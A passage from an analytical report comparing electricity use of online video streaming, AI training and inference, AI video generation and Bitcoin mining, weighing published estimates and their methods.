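Old data explain part of the difference. The Shift Project relied largely on a 2015 paper, and Kamiya cites research showing that the electricity needed to move a gigabyte has halved about every two years since 2000. At that rate, a figure for 2015 would be four times too high by 2019. The Shift Project also assumed that about a third of the data travelled over mobile networks, which use more electricity per gigabyte, but the share for Netflix was under 10%.

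The rest comes from a change in Kamiya's method. In February he still calculated network electricity per gigabyte, using 0.058 kWh instead of 0.488, which gives about 110 Wh for the average Netflix hour of 1.9 GB. In November he switched to a figure per hour of viewing, from research by Jens Malmodin of the network equipment maker Ericsson, and the result fell to 18 Wh.

In Malmodin's model, as the Carbon Trust describes it, a home internet line and its router together draw 16.5 watts whether or not anyone is using them. Kamiya's 18 Wh is therefore close to what they use during the hour of viewing and excludes their idle hours. Kamiya's February method would give about 170 Wh, and the Shift Project's figure would be less than five times as high. That figure was still much too high for 2019, but "ten times" overstates the error because it compares figures that divide up the same equipment's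 electricity in different ways.

### The Shift Project's reply

Efoui Hess and Geist (2020), in *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?*, accepted that the 1.6 kg figure was wrong but said the mistake had occurred in an interview, not in a report. The public figure did come from the interview, but the bit-and-byte error was already in the spreadsheet that the think tank had put online, as they acknowledge later in the same reply. Their checks had missed it because it barely affected the totals they were interested in.

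They also argued that the reports' results stood, since correcting the error changed the total for online video by only about 1%. The arithmetic is sound. The model estimated the total by multiplying the world's internet traffic by the electricity used per gigabyte. It used the video speed only to convert traffic into hours of viewing, from which it calculated the electricity used by screens, a trivial amount in the model.

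But this defence relies on the network figure that Kamiya disputed, because screens seemed trivial only next to such a high number. If networks use far less electricity per gigabyte, the reported total falls almost in proportion and screens become the largest item, so an error in the hours of viewing matters a great deal. The Shift Project (2020) said that nobody contested its reports' results, but Kamiya had contested the number those results depended on most.

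Efoui Hess and Geist pointed out that Kamiya's own February figures varied 32-fold, from 0.037 kWh for low-resolution video on a phone over Wi-Fi to 1.199 kWh for 4K video on a phone over 4G. Because these are different activities, the spread between them does not mean that either estimate is uncertain by a factor of 32. The twofold range in his average was a better measure of the uncertainty.

The Shift Project's strongest argument was that total viewing matters more than any single hour, and it said it had never designed its model to describe half an hour of Netflix. Kamiya agreed that viewing was growing quickly and that cheap, easy streaming encouraged more of it. But an estimate of total electricity use is only as reliable as the figure per hour or per gigabyte used to calculate it, so this argument does not justify the original estimate.

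One of Kamiya's comparisons was also unfair. He noted that the corrected figure implied 94 TWh a year for Netflix, 200 times the 0.45 TWh the company reported. The 94 TWh includes networks and viewers' televisions, but Netflix's figure doesn't. Counted the same way, Kamiya's own estimate of 0.077 kWh an hour implies about 9.4 TWh a year, which is still about 20 times what the company reported.

### Marks's criticism

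The media scholar Laura Marks defended the Shift Project in Simon Fraser University's *Why did the International Energy Association attack The Shift Project?* She objected that Kamiya had studied only Netflix, which is unusually efficient because it keeps its films on servers near viewers, while the Shift Project's estimate covered all online video.

This is a fair limitation of Kamiya's result, but it is too small to explain the difference from the Shift Project's corrected figure. Netflix's efficient delivery mainly affects the data-centre stage, which accounts for 4 of his 77 Wh. If another service used ten times as much energy at that stage, the total would rise to about 112 Wh, still a seventh of the Shift Project's figure. Choosing Netflix also raised his estimate in one respect, because its customers mostly watch on televisions, which use more power than the phones and tablets that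 accounted for more than 70% of YouTube viewing.

Marks also accused Kamiya of multiplying the Shift Project's calculations by eight to make them look ridiculous. The Shift Project's own account contradicts this, because the factor of eight was in its spreadsheet and in the figure its employee gave to AFP. Her complaint about his tone, and her suggestion that the IEA serves energy producers, have no bearing on whether 0.077 kWh is right. Her claim that the IEA's estimate for the world's data centres was low had more support. The IEA put their electricity use at 198 TWh in 2018, while GreenIT, the Borderstep Institute and the Shift Project gave estimates from about 300 to 500 TWh. But streaming accounts for only a small part of data centres' electricity use.

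### The Carbon Trust study and the effect of lower resolution

The Carbon Trust's 188 Wh an hour corresponds to about 55 grams of CO2-equivalent on the average European grid. Devices in the home, including the router, account for 89% of it. Emissions vary widely by country, from 3 grams in Sweden and 10 in France to 48 in the United Kingdom and 76 in Germany. These figures cover only the electricity used, not manufacturing the equipment or making the films.

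Netflix provided seed money for the study through DIMPACT, a group of media companies that also includes the BBC, ITV and Sky, but the Carbon Trust kept editorial control. Netflix later cited the result in *What the Latest Research on Streaming Emissions Tells Us* to argue that cutting emissions depended especially on device manufacturers, a conclusion that suits a streaming company. But the study's total is more than twice Kamiya's, so it is unlikely that the aim was to produce the smallest possible number. The study also thanks Kamiya and Malmodin for their help, so its agreement with Kamiya on the overall pattern is not independent confirmation. The French regulators' ranking of the stages is better evidence that the pattern is right.

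The study is most useful for comparing two ways to allocate the networks' electricity. The "conventional" method, which produced the 188 Wh, assigns each film the average electricity use per gigabyte. The "power model", from Malmodin, estimates marginal use by separating the electricity the equipment always uses from the small amount that varies with traffic.

Suppose a viewer with a fixed line switches from 4K, at 7 GB an hour, to standard definition, at 1 GB. By the average method, the network uses 0.0065 kWh per gigabyte and the router 0.025, so six fewer gigabytes save

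6 GB × 0.0315 kWh per GB = 0.189 kWh, or 189 Wh.

In the power model, reducing the data rate by 13.3 megabits per second doesn't change the router's power draw. The core network saves 0.03 watts for each megabit per second, or 0.40 watts. The access network saves 0.02 watts for each percentage point of the line's capacity freed, or 0.36 watts on the study's 75-megabit line. The total saving over an hour is about 0.8 Wh.

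| Change of setting | Saving per hour, average method | Saving per hour, power model |
|---|---|---|
| 4K to standard definition, fixed line | 189 Wh | 0.8 Wh |
| Maximum to automatic, phone on 4G | 275 Wh | 9 Wh |

Under the power model, lowering the resolution saves almost no electricity on a fixed line, whereas the average method implies that it saves more than switching off the television. On a mobile network, it saves more electricity than the phone itself uses, because a mast's power draw rises more with traffic than a fixed network's does. Arcep (2024) found the same contrast in France, where traffic has little effect on the electricity use of fixed networks and routers but increases that of mobile networks.

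The Carbon Trust compared the power model with consumption reported by a few telecoms companies and found that the model accounted for only about 60% of the electricity used by fixed networks and 70% of that used by mobile networks. Some of the missing electricity could vary with traffic. Even so, the saving on a fixed line would have to be more than 200 times larger to match the one calculated by the average method.

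The power model assumes that the equipment stays the same, and the Carbon Trust acknowledges that neither of its methods reflects peak demand. More economical video formats could cut peak traffic by about 54%, according to a March 2026 study by the French telecoms federation described in LaFibre.info's *Analyse de l'étude de la Fédération Française des Télécoms* (2026). Network operators have an interest in that conclusion, since it puts the burden on video companies. If it is right, lowering resolution across whole platforms could delay the purchase of new equipment. How much electricity that would save is unclear, because new network equipment is usually more efficient than the equipment it replaces.

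### Short clips and phones

The dispute centred on films and series, but people now also watch a lot of short clips on phones. ENGIE Impact's *Electricity consumption of videos viewed on Meta's platforms*, a consultancy's memo for Meta, estimated that videos on Facebook and Instagram used 2.2 TWh in Europe in 2022. Mobile networks accounted for 58% of this, fixed networks and home routers for 35%, and viewers' devices for 7%.

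The memo doesn't state the electricity used per hour of viewing, but its assumptions imply about 30 Wh. It assumes 11.5 trillion views of 23 seconds each, or about 73 billion hours in total. The hourly figure is less than half of Kamiya's for Netflix, mainly because the calculation assumes that almost nobody watches on a television. For the same reason, networks account for a much larger share of the electricity than they do for Netflix.

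ENGIE Impact then applied Malmodin's model to a typical user who watches about 100 clips a day over a 4G network. The network uses 28.8 Wh a day to serve that user even when it carries no data, and the clips raise this by 2.9%, or less than 1 Wh. The memo's average method attributes about 70 Wh to an hour of mobile viewing, while the marginal method attributes a little over 1 Wh. Meta obviously prefers the smaller figure, but the larger one is the right one to use for an annual total.

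The memo leaves out Meta's own data centres on the grounds that their electricity use for video is commercially sensitive. Data centre electricity use is small for Netflix, but a platform that constantly receives new uploads does more work per hour watched, and outsiders cannot tell how much more.

Soltani Nezhad, Hennequin and colleagues at Radboud University and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured part of the chain directly for *Quantifying the Life Cycle Environmental Impacts of Video-on-Demand Streaming*. A phone used 2.2 to 2.8 Wh an hour and a router about 5.9 Wh. Reducing the resolution from 1440p to 720p saved 0.15 Wh an hour at the router and 0.23 Wh on the phone, while halving the screen's brightness saved 0.58 Wh. These measurements support the power model's assumption that a router draws nearly the same power however much data passes through it. The project is meant to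 cover the full life cycle, but its poster uses placeholder values for film production, data centres and networks, so only the home measurements are new evidence.

### A rough world total

Soltani Nezhad and colleagues cite an estimate of 833 hours of streaming a year per user, or about 2.3 hours a day. If about 6 billion people use the internet, that makes 5 trillion hours a year. The table multiplies those hours by each of the three estimates of electricity per hour to estimate streaming's worldwide electricity use.

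| Electricity per hour | World total with screens | World total without screens |
|---|---|---|
| ENGIE Impact, mostly phones: 30 Wh | 150 TWh | 140 TWh |
| Kamiya, Netflix: 77 Wh | 385 TWh | 110 TWh |
| Carbon Trust, European average: 188 Wh | 940 TWh | 510 TWh |

The Carbon Trust's figure cannot apply to the whole world. Applied worldwide, its 71 Wh per hour for the router would come to 355 TWh a year, as much as about 4 billion 10-watt routers use running all year. That is roughly one router for every two people, but families share routers and many people go online only by phone. The European average is also based on far more television viewing than is likely worldwide.

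Two other calculations help narrow the range. According to IEA figures from around 2019, the world's data transmission networks used about 250 TWh a year. Video makes up 65% to 80% of internet traffic, according to the Dutch researchers, so its share in proportion to data would be 160 to 200 TWh, excluding screens. In France, all audiovisual media used 13 TWh in 2022, or 2.9% of the country's electricity. Video on demand and video-sharing platforms caused 27% of the carbon footprint of all video viewing. If they also used 27% of the 13 TWh, they accounted for about 0.8% of France's electricity. The same percentage of world demand in 2025 would be about 250 TWh, including screens.

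A reasonable estimate is therefore that streaming uses 150 to 400 TWh a year including screens, or about 0.5% to 1.3% of world electricity demand in 2025, and 100 to 200 TWh excluding them. The true figures could lie outside these ranges. The number of viewing hours is the least reliable input, since it comes from a single secondhand estimate, and every total is proportional to it. Netflix and YouTube together accounted for only about half a trillion hours around 2019, a tenth of the 5 trillion assumed here, so social media, other services and growth since then would have to supply the rest. Multiplying each person's hours by the electricity of a whole television also overstates the total, because people who watch together share a screen, and the French regulators count 1.35 viewers per television.

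Estimates of network electricity use are uncertain too. Soltani Nezhad and colleagues put data networks at 1.5% of the world's electricity, which would be about 480 TWh at 2025 demand, nearly twice the older IEA figure. If that electricity were divided by traffic, video would account for more than 300 TWh, excluding screens.

Data centres use much less electricity. At the Carbon Trust's 1.3 Wh an hour and the 3.7 Wh implied by Netflix's reported consumption, 5 trillion hours of viewing would use 7 to 19 TWh a year in data centres, if every service were as efficient as the companies behind these figures. This is the streaming figure most comparable to the usual estimates for AI, which count data centres but not users' devices. It covers storing and sending finished video, not generating video with AI.

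## Electricity used to train and run AI models

Most of the electricity an AI model uses goes to data-centre chips running at high power, because the model has to compute every answer anew, whereas a streaming service sends out finished files.

### Where the electricity goes

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. During training, thousands of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) process an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the predictions. The accelerators run near full power for weeks or months, and the electricity they use doesn't depend on how many people later use the model.

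During inference, the model first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates its answer one token at a time. Generating the answer usually takes more energy, because the chips must read the model's parameters from memory for every token. One reading can serve many users, so companies process requests in batches.

GPUs use only part of an AI server's electricity. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a two-GPU server running a coding agent. The GPUs drew 56% of the power, the CPUs 24% and memory 1%, while fans, power conversion and other parts took the rest. Across all their tests, readings from the GPUs alone missed 41% to 45% of the server's electricity use, which doesn't include cooling the building.

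### A formula for one request

The energy for one request is roughly

energy = (server power × time ÷ requests served together + share of idle capacity) × PUE

where PUE (power usage effectiveness) covers the building's cooling and other overhead.

A server with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators draws at most 10.2 kilowatts and typically about 70% of that when busy, according to Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. That comes to about 7,100 watts. Suppose the server answers 100 requests at once and each takes 13 seconds:

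7,100 W × 13 s ÷ 100 = 923 joules, or 0.256 Wh

Companies also keep spare servers running for busy periods. If these add 10%, or 0.026 Wh, and the PUE is 1.2, the total is

(0.256 + 0.026) × 1.2 = 0.34 Wh.

The number of requests served together has the largest effect on energy use per answer. Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, under increasing load. The last column of the table shows the energy needed for a 300-token answer, calculated from their measurements of energy per token.

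| Load | Server power | Tokens per second | Energy for a 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | about 1,430 W | 48 | 2.5 Wh |
| 1 new request per second | 1,185 W | 401 | 0.25 Wh |
| 4 new requests per second | 1,327 W | 1,158 | 0.10 Wh |
| 16 new requests per second | 1,375 W | 1,494 | 0.08 Wh |

The first row comes from maths problems and the others from ordinary chat prompts, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Even so, an analyst who ignores batching can easily overestimate a request's energy use tenfold.

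One of the most repeated figures in the debate is researcher Alex de Vries's 2023 estimate that a ChatGPT query used about 3 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, now consider that estimate outdated, partly because it assumed that queries are processed one at a time rather than in batches.

### Figures for a typical text request

Google has published the most detailed company figure. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh of this, processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle machines 0.02 Wh and building overhead 0.02 Wh. They identified every model behind the app, including the smaller ones that route and rank prompts, and matched the models to the machines running them. They then measured electricity at the machines'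 power supplies and added the electricity used by idle machines and building overhead.

Google's figure for the median prompt excludes training, data storage, the user's device and networks outside the data centre. Counting only active accelerators, as earlier researchers had, would have given 0.10 Wh, so Google did not choose the narrowest boundary available. But it did not publish the length of the median prompt, the hardware or the mix of models, so outsiders cannot reproduce the figure.

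Elsworth and colleagues also report that the energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. If so, the median was about 8 Wh in May 2024. Older, much higher estimates for chatbots may therefore have been accurate when analysts made them, but they are too high for a typical prompt now.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh, but he did not say how this was calculated or what it included. The research organisation Epoch AI independently estimated about 0.3 Wh. It assumed that OpenAI's GPT-4o used about 100 billion parameters for each token, and calculated the energy H100 chips would need to generate a 500-token answer.

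Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per request for large models, with half of requests between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They combined published server speeds with a range of answer lengths, power levels and PUEs. Google measured its machines, while Epoch AI and Oviedo's team worked from hardware and model size. These different methods gave similar results, so they are decent evidence that a short text exchange in 2025 used a few tenths of a watt-hour. Altman's figure adds little because it is unclear what it measures.

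### Long inputs, reasoning and agents

People now give models whole documents to read, and many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Agents also plan tasks, run programs, read the results and call the model again. The table includes Epoch AI's estimates for long inputs and the IEA's for agents, both as reported by Our World in Data.

| Request | Energy | What the figure covers |
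|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Servers, idle machines and overhead |
| Average ChatGPT query, according to Altman | 0.34 Wh | Not stated |
| Input of 7,500 words, Epoch AI | 2.5 Wh | Estimate from hardware and model size |
| Answer of about 5,000 tokens, Oviedo and colleagues | 3.9 Wh | Servers and overhead |
| Input of 75,000 words, Epoch AI | 40 Wh | Estimate from hardware and model size |
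| Agent request, IEA | 1.1 Wh | GPUs only |
| Agent request with reasoning, IEA | about 50 Wh | GPUs only |
| Coding task run on its own, Luo and colleagues | 830 Wh | Whole server, without cooling |

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models and found that solving a problem with reasoning took 25 times as much GPU energy as an ordinary reply (about 1.3 Wh against 0.05 Wh). Reasoning used more energy because the answers were ten times as long and because they took up more of the chips' memory, which left room for fewer requests in each batch and so raised the energy per token. With Qwen 3 32B, for example, a GPU could serve 512 chats at once but only 128 reasoning requests.

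The IEA's agent figures assume four to six successive calls to the model, and they may be too low or too high. Ritchie writes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that GPUs use only 50% to 60% of the energy in a very large data centre, so a complete count could nearly double the 50 Wh. But the IEA drew on AI Energy Score, a benchmark that Elsworth and colleagues describe as handling one request at a time, which makes each request appear to use more energy than it would in a busy commercial service.

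The 830 Wh figure for a coding task calls for the same caution. It is Luo and colleagues' average for 50 tasks from a benchmark of real software problems, each run alone on their server. The GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was writing and 150 watts while the agent ran tests or searched files, when a commercial service could have used them for other users. Luo and colleagues' figures imply about 51,000 generated tokens per task. At the efficiency they measured for busy chat, those tokens would take 13 Wh, not counting the energy needed to process a context that grows with every step. A commercial service probably uses between 13 and 830 Wh per task.

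A median barely reflects long requests. In the model built by Oviedo and colleagues, a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.7 GWh, including spare capacity. If a tenth of the queries become long ones, the daily total rises to 1.7 GWh and the average rises from 0.7 to 1.7 Wh per query. The long queries then account for more than 60% of the energy, but the median hardly moves because nine out of ten queries are still short. Google's median figure is correct for an ordinary prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give Gemini's total.

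The figures from Google and OpenAI describe 2025, and usage has changed since. Agents have raised the median prompt length from roughly 1,000 tokens to 68,000, according to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026). *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, a November 2026 review, describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored and suggests measuring energy per successfully completed task.

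Ritchie calculates that a hundred simple questions a day use about 30 Wh. Someone who sends 24 agent requests a day at 100 Wh each uses 2.4 kWh, about 7% of the average American's daily share of national electricity use.

### Training

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 0.31 TWh. That is more than 700 times the electricity used to train BLOOM, the older model described earlier, but only 0.2% of the 155 TWh that the IEA attributes to AI-focused data centres in 2025.

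If a model is popular enough, running it (inference) eventually uses more energy than training it, but the split is uncertain. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* puts inference at up to 90% of a model's lifetime energy. According to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks* (2026), about three-fifths of the energy Google reported for machine learning went to inference, but that figure comes from a 2022 paper, published before chatbots became widespread.

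If those shares applied to the 155 TWh, training would use between 16 and 62 TWh, enough for 50 to 200 models the size of Grok 4. Few companies train models that large, so if either share is roughly right for 2025, most training electricity must have gone to smaller models, experiments and failed runs. Estimates for a single finished model leave these out. Inference probably uses more than half of AI's electricity, but the small figure for Grok 4 does not show that training as a whole is negligible.

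### AI video generation

A video model produces every frame of a clip and refines the frames over many passes, so it needs far more computing than a chatbot. Chung and colleagues measured between 7 and 322 Wh of GPU energy per clip for models that anyone can download. The highest figure was for a 129-frame high-definition clip.

Such measurements don't show how many videos people make. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate that number. For 54 days between February and April 2026, they recorded every video in the public feed of Sora, OpenAI's video service, and counted 3.3 million, equivalent to 22 million a year. They also tracked a public counter on the website of another service, HeyGen, for 90 days and calculated a rate of 111 million a year.

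The researchers measured at least 133 million videos a year from these two services. Figures announced by six other providers brought the total to about 6.2 billion, including 3.8 billion from Grok Imagine. Because the remaining providers publish nothing, the researchers allowed for as many as 9.5 billion and used a central estimate of 7.16 billion for 2026. They measured only about 2% of the 6.2 billion themselves, so the total depends heavily on what a few companies chose to disclose.

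They then estimated how long one GPU would take to make a typical clip and how many GPUs the industry would need. Their central estimate for 2026 is that the industry would use 724 GWh (0.72 TWh) and need 72,600 GPUs. Making one video uses 24.4 Wh at the GPU, but the total comes to about 100 Wh per video because it also includes idle GPUs, the rest of the server, cooling and training. Training accounts for about a third of the total, and storing the finished videos uses almost none.

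Coignion and colleagues considered three scenarios for 2030. All three assume more efficient chips, software that improves by about 10% a year and GPUs that spend less time idle. "Usage stagnation" keeps the number, length and resolution of videos at their 2026 levels. In the "Reference" scenario, the number of videos doubles each year until 2029 and rises by 60% in 2030, while their length and resolution increase. "Mass adoption" assumes the same increases in length and resolution but much faster growth in the number of videos.

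| Scenario | Videos a year | GPU energy per video | Yearly electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 estimate | 7.2 billion | 24.4 Wh | 0.72 TWh |
| Usage stagnation, 2030 | 7.2 billion | 10.2 Wh | 0.44 TWh |
| Reference, 2030 | about 92 billion | 214 Wh | 53.6 TWh |
| Mass adoption, 2030 | 430 billion | 214 Wh | 250 TWh |

In the Reference scenario, electricity use grows 74-fold while the number of videos grows about 13-fold. Most of the difference comes from longer, higher-resolution clips, because a clip's energy use rises almost with the square of its length and resolution. Mass adoption would mean about one video a week for every person on Earth. The researchers present it as a test of the model, not a forecast.

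They describe all their results as lower bounds because they leave out video editing tools, sound and the delivery of videos to viewers. But some of their other assumptions could make the results too high. They adjusted the energy per clip to match one published estimate for one commercial model, Seedance 1.5. Google's Veo 3, the most efficient commercial model they cite, uses less than a third as much energy relative to the same baseline. If every service were as efficient as Veo 3, the 2026 total would fall to about 390 GWh.

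The assumed rate of improvement matters even more for 2030. The researchers found that software would have to improve by about 75% a year to keep emissions at their 2026 level in the Reference scenario, but the fastest rate they tested was 30%. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. That rate mostly reflects text and may not apply to video or last until 2030, but it makes 10% a year look pessimistic. Demand could also be lower than projected. OpenAI closed Sora's app and website shortly after the researchers finished collecting their data.

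The training estimate is the weakest part of the model, as Coignion and colleagues acknowledge. No provider they studied discloses how much electricity training uses, so they scaled up figures from a few small open models and assumed 20 to 40 training runs a year across the industry. The 2026 estimate is a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude, while the 2030 figures mainly show how much the total depends on the number and quality of the videos.

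### Two routes to an annual total

Analysts estimate AI's total electricity use by starting from the hardware rather than adding up requests, because companies do not publish how many requests of each kind they handle.

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, using a model based on server shipments and the power servers draw. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh of this, about 0.5% of the world's electricity, and other data centres used 330 TWh. Electricity use rose that year by 17% across all data centres and by 50% in AI-focused ones. This implies that AI-focused centres added about 52 TWh, nearly three-quarters of the total increase.

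De Vries, who now publishes as Alex de Vries-Gao, estimates AI's power demand from the supply of chips. AI accelerators need advanced packaging, a manufacturing step that joins the processor to its memory, and only a few factories can do it. He used estimates of packaging capacity to work out how many accelerators manufacturers could produce, then multiplied by the power each would draw in use. In 2025 he calculated that AI systems could draw up to 23 GW by the end of the year. Packaging capacity is a sensible basis for the estimate because four AI chip designers took about 90% of the world's supply in 2025, according to evidence cited by Coignion and colleagues.

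The 23 GW figure is for the end of 2025, when more chips were running than in January. Drawing that much power all year would use 201 TWh. If demand had instead grown by half over the year, the average would have been about 19 GW and the total about 168 TWh, close to the IEA's figure of 155 TWh.

The similarity between the two totals is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because both methods start with the equipment that manufacturers make or ship, then assume how much of it is running and how hard. Chips waiting for a building or a grid connection use no electricity. If the analysts using each method overestimate how busy the chips are, both totals will be too high.

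The IEA's "AI-focused" category covers whole facilities with large numbers of accelerators, so it includes any other work those facilities do and leaves out AI that runs in ordinary data centres, such as a model that ranks posts or filters spam. If AI used a tenth of the electricity in the other data centres, the 2025 total would be 188 TWh instead of 155. Nobody has published data that would settle the share. Neither category includes phones and laptops that run small models themselves.

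Known uses account for little of the 155 TWh. Ritchie, who also wrote the Our World in Data article, points out that 10 billion text queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the total. Adding the 2026 estimate for video generators and the training of Grok 4 brings the share to about 3%.

Ritchie's most plausible explanation for the gap is that companies use AI throughout the internet, in search summaries, social media feeds, advertising, translation and office software. Agents could account for some of the rest. At 100 Wh per request, agents would have to handle about 1.4 billion requests a day to use 50 TWh a year. The IEA did not derive its total from queries, so the gap does not mean the total is wrong. Given the gap, the small amount of electricity a chatbot question uses is almost no help in estimating AI's total use.

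### A much higher estimate for 2026

Kolasi and Damiani (2026) argue in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* that counting only data-centre electricity misses the industry behind AI. They estimate AI's footprint in 2026 at almost 1,900 TWh, or 1.1% of the world's energy use. Most of this is primary energy, so it is not comparable with the IEA's 155 TWh of electricity.

| Item | Energy in 2026 |
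|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity, as primary energy | 709 TWh |
| Extra energy use that AI causes elsewhere | 568 TWh |
| Industrial robots | 248 TWh |
| Chip manufacturing | 120 TWh |
| Freight | 80 TWh |
| Steel and other metals | 71 TWh |
| Making renewable energy equipment | 70 TWh |
| Construction and data networks | 23 TWh |

Kolasi and Damiani start with S&P Global's figure of 788 TWh for data centres' electricity use in 2025 and assume that AI accounts for 40% of it, or 315 TWh. They convert this to 709 TWh of primary energy, mainly by assuming that fossil-fuel power stations turn 36% of their fuel's energy into electricity. The same conversion would raise Bitcoin's 150 to 185 TWh of electricity a year to roughly 340 to 420 TWh of primary energy.

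Kolasi and Damiani's 315 TWh is about twice the IEA's figure for the year before, partly because S&P's total includes cryptocurrency mining. They defend including it by arguing that miners are converting their sites to AI. But applying the 40% share to the whole total counts 40% of mining as AI, and they offer no evidence for that. Subtracting 150 to 200 TWh for mining before applying the share would lower the estimate of AI's electricity use to between 235 and 255 TWh.

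That range is plausible for 2026. If electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% again, it would reach about 233 TWh. The 40% share is an assumption, as Kolasi and Damiani acknowledge. They have a reasonable case for going above one-third, because some methods count only the servers that contain GPUs and leave out the ordinary processors that prepare training data and the network equipment that links the accelerators.

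The next two items, which make up 43% of the total, are much harder to defend as part of AI's energy use. Kolasi and Damiani count all of the world's roughly 5 million industrial robots as AI, including those that repeat a fixed movement. The 568 TWh is their estimate of the rebound effect, the extra use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. They assume that AI saves ten times the energy it consumes and that this extra use equals 140% of the saving. At 100%, the item would be zero, and below that it would be a net saving.

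The remaining items, which cover chips, materials, freight and construction, come to about 364 TWh. The usual figures leave out this energy, which is real even though the amounts are rough. For freight, Kolasi and Damiani assume that data centres account for about 1% of the world's total because they use about 1% of its primary energy. For steel and other metals, they assign 60% of the energy embodied in all existing data centres to 2026 alone.

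If the 364 TWh is even approximately right, supplying AI with buildings and equipment takes about half as much primary energy as running it.

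## AI, Bitcoin and streaming side by side

The energy totals usually given for AI, Bitcoin and streaming cover different equipment. The 155 TWh figure for AI in 2025 covers only data centres, whereas streaming totals often include viewers' televisions.

Adding users' devices barely changes the AI figure. Suppose people send 10 billion chatbot queries a day, the number Ritchie uses for a rough calculation, and each query occupies a 30-watt laptop for a minute. The laptops would use 0.5 Wh per query, or about 1.8 TWh a year, which is roughly 1% of AI's total. Text also adds very little network traffic. Including devices hardly changes Bitcoin's total either, since sending a payment takes a few seconds on a phone.

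Cambridge's best figures for Bitcoin's energy use are for single dates, so the 2025 total has to be estimated from them. The Cambridge researchers estimated a rate of 138 TWh a year for June 2024 and, as The Energy Mag reports, 190 TWh a year for December 2025. A straight line between the two gives 173 TWh a year for mid-2025, a fair estimate of the year's total.

| Technology | What the figure includes | Electricity in 2025 | Share of world electricity | Confidence |
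|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI-focused data centres, with cooling | 155 TWh (90–200) | 0.5% (0.3–0.6%) | Medium |
| Bitcoin | Mining machines, with cooling | 173 TWh (150–190) | 0.5% (0.5–0.6%) | Medium |
| Streaming | Data centres only | 7–19 TWh | 0.02–0.06% | Low |
| Streaming | Data centres, networks and home routers | 100–200 TWh | 0.3–0.6% | Low |
| Streaming | All of the above and screens | 150–400 TWh | 0.5–1.3% | Low |

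In data centres and mining sites alone, Bitcoin and AI use similar amounts of electricity, and streaming uses at most about an eighth as much as AI. Adding networks and home routers brings streaming roughly level with the other two, and adding screens probably puts it first. So people who say streaming uses more electricity than AI are counting televisions, and those who say it uses less are usually counting only data centres.

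The low end of the AI range comes from a narrower definition. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) reports that the IEA attributed 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024 to AI systems, about 62 TWh. Growth of 50% would bring that to 93 TWh in 2025. The IEA's newer "AI-focused" category covers whole facilities and implies about 103 TWh for 2024. The high end allows for AI that runs in ordinary data centres.

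The Cambridge index is a partial check on the straight line for Bitcoin. Simon Fraser University's *Which uses more electricity, AI or crypto?* (2025) quotes the index at 187 TWh on 30 July 2025, about 6% above the line's value for that date. The index's lower and upper bounds that day were 95 and 419 TWh, but both rest on extreme assumptions about miners' machines.

The estimates for streaming are the least reliable of the three. RESET quotes Maria Zeitz, who heads a German project on greener streaming, saying that published estimates range from 36 to 440 grams of CO2-equivalent an hour. Annual figures for individual companies are no more reliable. The Mozilla Foundation puts Netflix's emissions at about 1.1 million tonnes a year and also gives 100 grams for an hour of viewing. At that rate, the audience it describes, 200 million subscribers watching three hours a day, would produce about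 22 million tonnes a year. The 1.1 million figure probably covers only Netflix's own operations.

### Whether AI has passed Bitcoin

In *Artificial intelligence*, de Vries-Gao (2025) made the best-known forecast that AI would overtake Bitcoin in power use by the end of 2025. He estimated that AI hardware made in 2023 and 2024 could draw up to 9.4 GW. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that packages most AI chips, planned to double its packaging capacity again in 2025, so he calculated that the total could reach 23 GW by the end of the year.

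News stories turned this into a yearly total. FullyCrypto's *AI Data Centers to Out-Energy Bitcoin by 2026* converted 23 GW into 201 TWh and said AI would "dwarf" Bitcoin's 176 TWh. "Dwarf" exaggerates a 14% difference, and the conversion assumes that AI uses power at its year-end rate all year.

A fair test of the forecast compares the rates at which AI and Bitcoin were using electricity in December 2025. Besides de Vries-Gao's figure, there are two ways to estimate AI's rate. First, if AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh over the year while growing steadily by 50%, their rate by the end of December was about 189 TWh a year. Second, Epoch AI counted the chips that the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 and estimates that running all of them at full load, with their servers and cooling, would take about 30 GW. At the 65% average load that de Vries-Gao assumes, they would draw an average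 of 19.5 GW.

| Estimate for the end of 2025 | Power | Equivalent over a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI, from Epoch AI's chip count at 65% load | 19.5 GW | 171 TWh |
| AI, from the IEA's total with steady growth | 21.5 GW | 189 TWh |
| Bitcoin, from Cambridge's preliminary survey | 21.7 GW | 190 TWh |
| AI, de Vries-Gao's forecast | 23 GW | 201 TWh |

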